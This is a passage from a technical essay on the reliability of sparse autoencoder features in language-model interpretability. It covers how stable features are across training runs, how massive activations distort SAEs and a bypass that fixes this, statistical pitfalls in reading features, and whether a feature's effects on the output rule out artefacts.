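A feature may be meaningful even if it does not recur in another SAE. Suppose one SAE has features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another has a feature along (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). This direction lies in the space spanned by the first three, but its similarity to each of them is only 0.58, so it would count as unmatched. Gerasimov and colleagues found this kind of pattern in GPT-2, where the features that did not recur across runs still lay in much the same subspace.

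Even so, unstable features deserve more caution. Removing them affected the model's loss much less than removing stable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones.

The rate of recurrence also depends on the SAE's design. With similar numbers of active features, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in a ReLU SAE with an activation penalty, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE, although the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), an SAE with only 15 features had a match rate of 93% between training runs, compared with the roughly 30% the paper cites for large SAEs. A small dictionary has fewer ways to divide the same activations,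 so its high match rate does not make each feature more meaningful.

### A few very large activations

Some language models produce extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream, often at the first token of a text. These values can concentrate most of the variance in the activations along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, shows how this can distort the features an SAE learns and the features that researchers choose to study.

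Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the SAE has to reconstruct (100, 0). It can use one feature with direction (1, 0) and an activation of 100. It can also use two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 83.3, because their second entries cancel. TopK training doesn't favour the single feature if its limit on active features allows both, so different runs can learn different combinations. A penalty on total activation favours the single feature, because its activation is 100 and the pair's total is 167.

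These combinations also look important under ablation. Removing the first of the two features halves the large value and adds a large error in an unrelated direction, leaving (50, −66.7). In four other models, as in the Pythia-70M ablations described earlier, the error outside the dominant direction accounted for most or all of the increase in loss.

A researcher who starts with the features that matter most under ablation may be starting with features that are less likely than most to reappear in another training run. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features by ablation effect had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

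The proposed remedy, a bypass, removes the dominant direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction. In the models with this problem, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The top features of Pythia-1.4B also became easier to describe. When one language model wrote the descriptions and another used them to pick out activating texts, the score rose from 0.551, barely above chance, to 0.732.

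The size of that gain depends on the models used. When the two language models swapped roles, the score rose only from 0.669 to 0.743. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, scores fell after the bypass. The bypass also changes which features rank highest, so the comparison does not show that the same features became clearer.

For an existing SAE, we can compute the cosine similarity between a feature's direction and the dominant direction. When the study left out features whose squared similarity was at least 0.01, 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred, without retraining. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on activation did not show the problem, so it is a less likely explanation for the one-layer features of 2023.

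### Mistakes by the reader

Choosing which features to show can also produce an artefact. Bricken and colleagues added blind ratings of other features because their four main ones were easy cases. Korznikov and colleagues, who criticise this kind of work, face the same problem. They illustrate their random baselines with features for measurements and kindness, but they looked for such examples among the best-scoring of 200 features. The examples show that partly random SAEs can contain features that look interpretable, but they don't show that such features are typical.

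Searching for a feature that matches a chosen concept has a similar effect. If none of an SAE's 16,384 features had any real relationship with deception, for example, about 819 would correlate with it at the usual 5% significance level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that even some activations of a randomly initialised BERT correlate with the sentiment of film reviews. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove such weak correlations, but not an effect that is well above chance and equally large in a random network. We therefore need to compare the result with a random network as well.

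Testing a guess on the examples that suggested it is a subtler mistake. Suppose a reader could notice any of 500 unrelated themes, each present in a fifth of all texts. In ten texts chosen at random, a given theme has about a 0.6% chance of appearing in at least six, so on average about three of the themes will. The reader would find one of them and see that it fits most of the examples, but it would fit only about two of ten new texts.

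The new texts should also vary the wording. In Huang and colleagues' paraphrase tests, features active at least half the time stayed on in more than 95% of cases, compared with about 60% for rare features. Testing on new texts is therefore most important for the narrow features that make the most attractive examples.

### Do effects on the output rule out an artefact?

Bricken and colleagues respond to many of these doubts. They accept that patterns in the text could make the contexts that activate a feature look coherent, but argue that the feature's sensible effects on the output must come from the model, because SAE training did not use those effects.

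This reply is too broad if any effect on the output counts, because the random-dictionary results show that a large effect is no sign that a feature is meaningful. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) counted the features of a Gemma-2-2B SAE whose estimated effect on the output exceeded a threshold, which they set so that 2% of the trained SAE's features, or 328, would pass. With random feature directions, 225 still passed. With a random encoder, 3,040 passed, which they explain by saying that the trained encoder keeps irrelevant features off.

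Successful edits are better evidence, but the soft-frozen SAE was as good at editing facts as the trained one. The editing test trains a mask that selects which features to swap, so poorly chosen features can succeed as a group. If an SAE reconstructs the vectors for Paris and Tokyo well, swapping enough of its features will turn one into the other, whatever the individual features represent. The fully frozen decoder, which reconstructs less well, scored only 0.55.

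None of these results tests the narrower claim that a single feature's promoted tokens fit its contexts. Even if a frozen-decoder feature is active only on Arabic text, its direction is random, so it should usually not favour Arabic tokens. The interpretability scores of Korznikov and colleagues would not reveal this mismatch because they use only the contexts. A direct comparison would be to repeat the test in which Claude predicted promoted tokens from descriptions of contexts, this time on SAEs with random decoder directions.

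Agreement between the contexts that activate a feature and the tokens it predicts can still be trivial when the feature promotes the same token that activates it, as early-layer features tend to do in models that share one matrix between embedding and unembedding. A shared matrix doesn't easily explain agreement in the one-layer model, whose feature directions are mixtures of MLP neurons. It also can't explain a feature that promotes something different from what activates it, such as the "pone" feature, which promotes the full stop. To predict that full stop, the model must have learned something about how the text continues.
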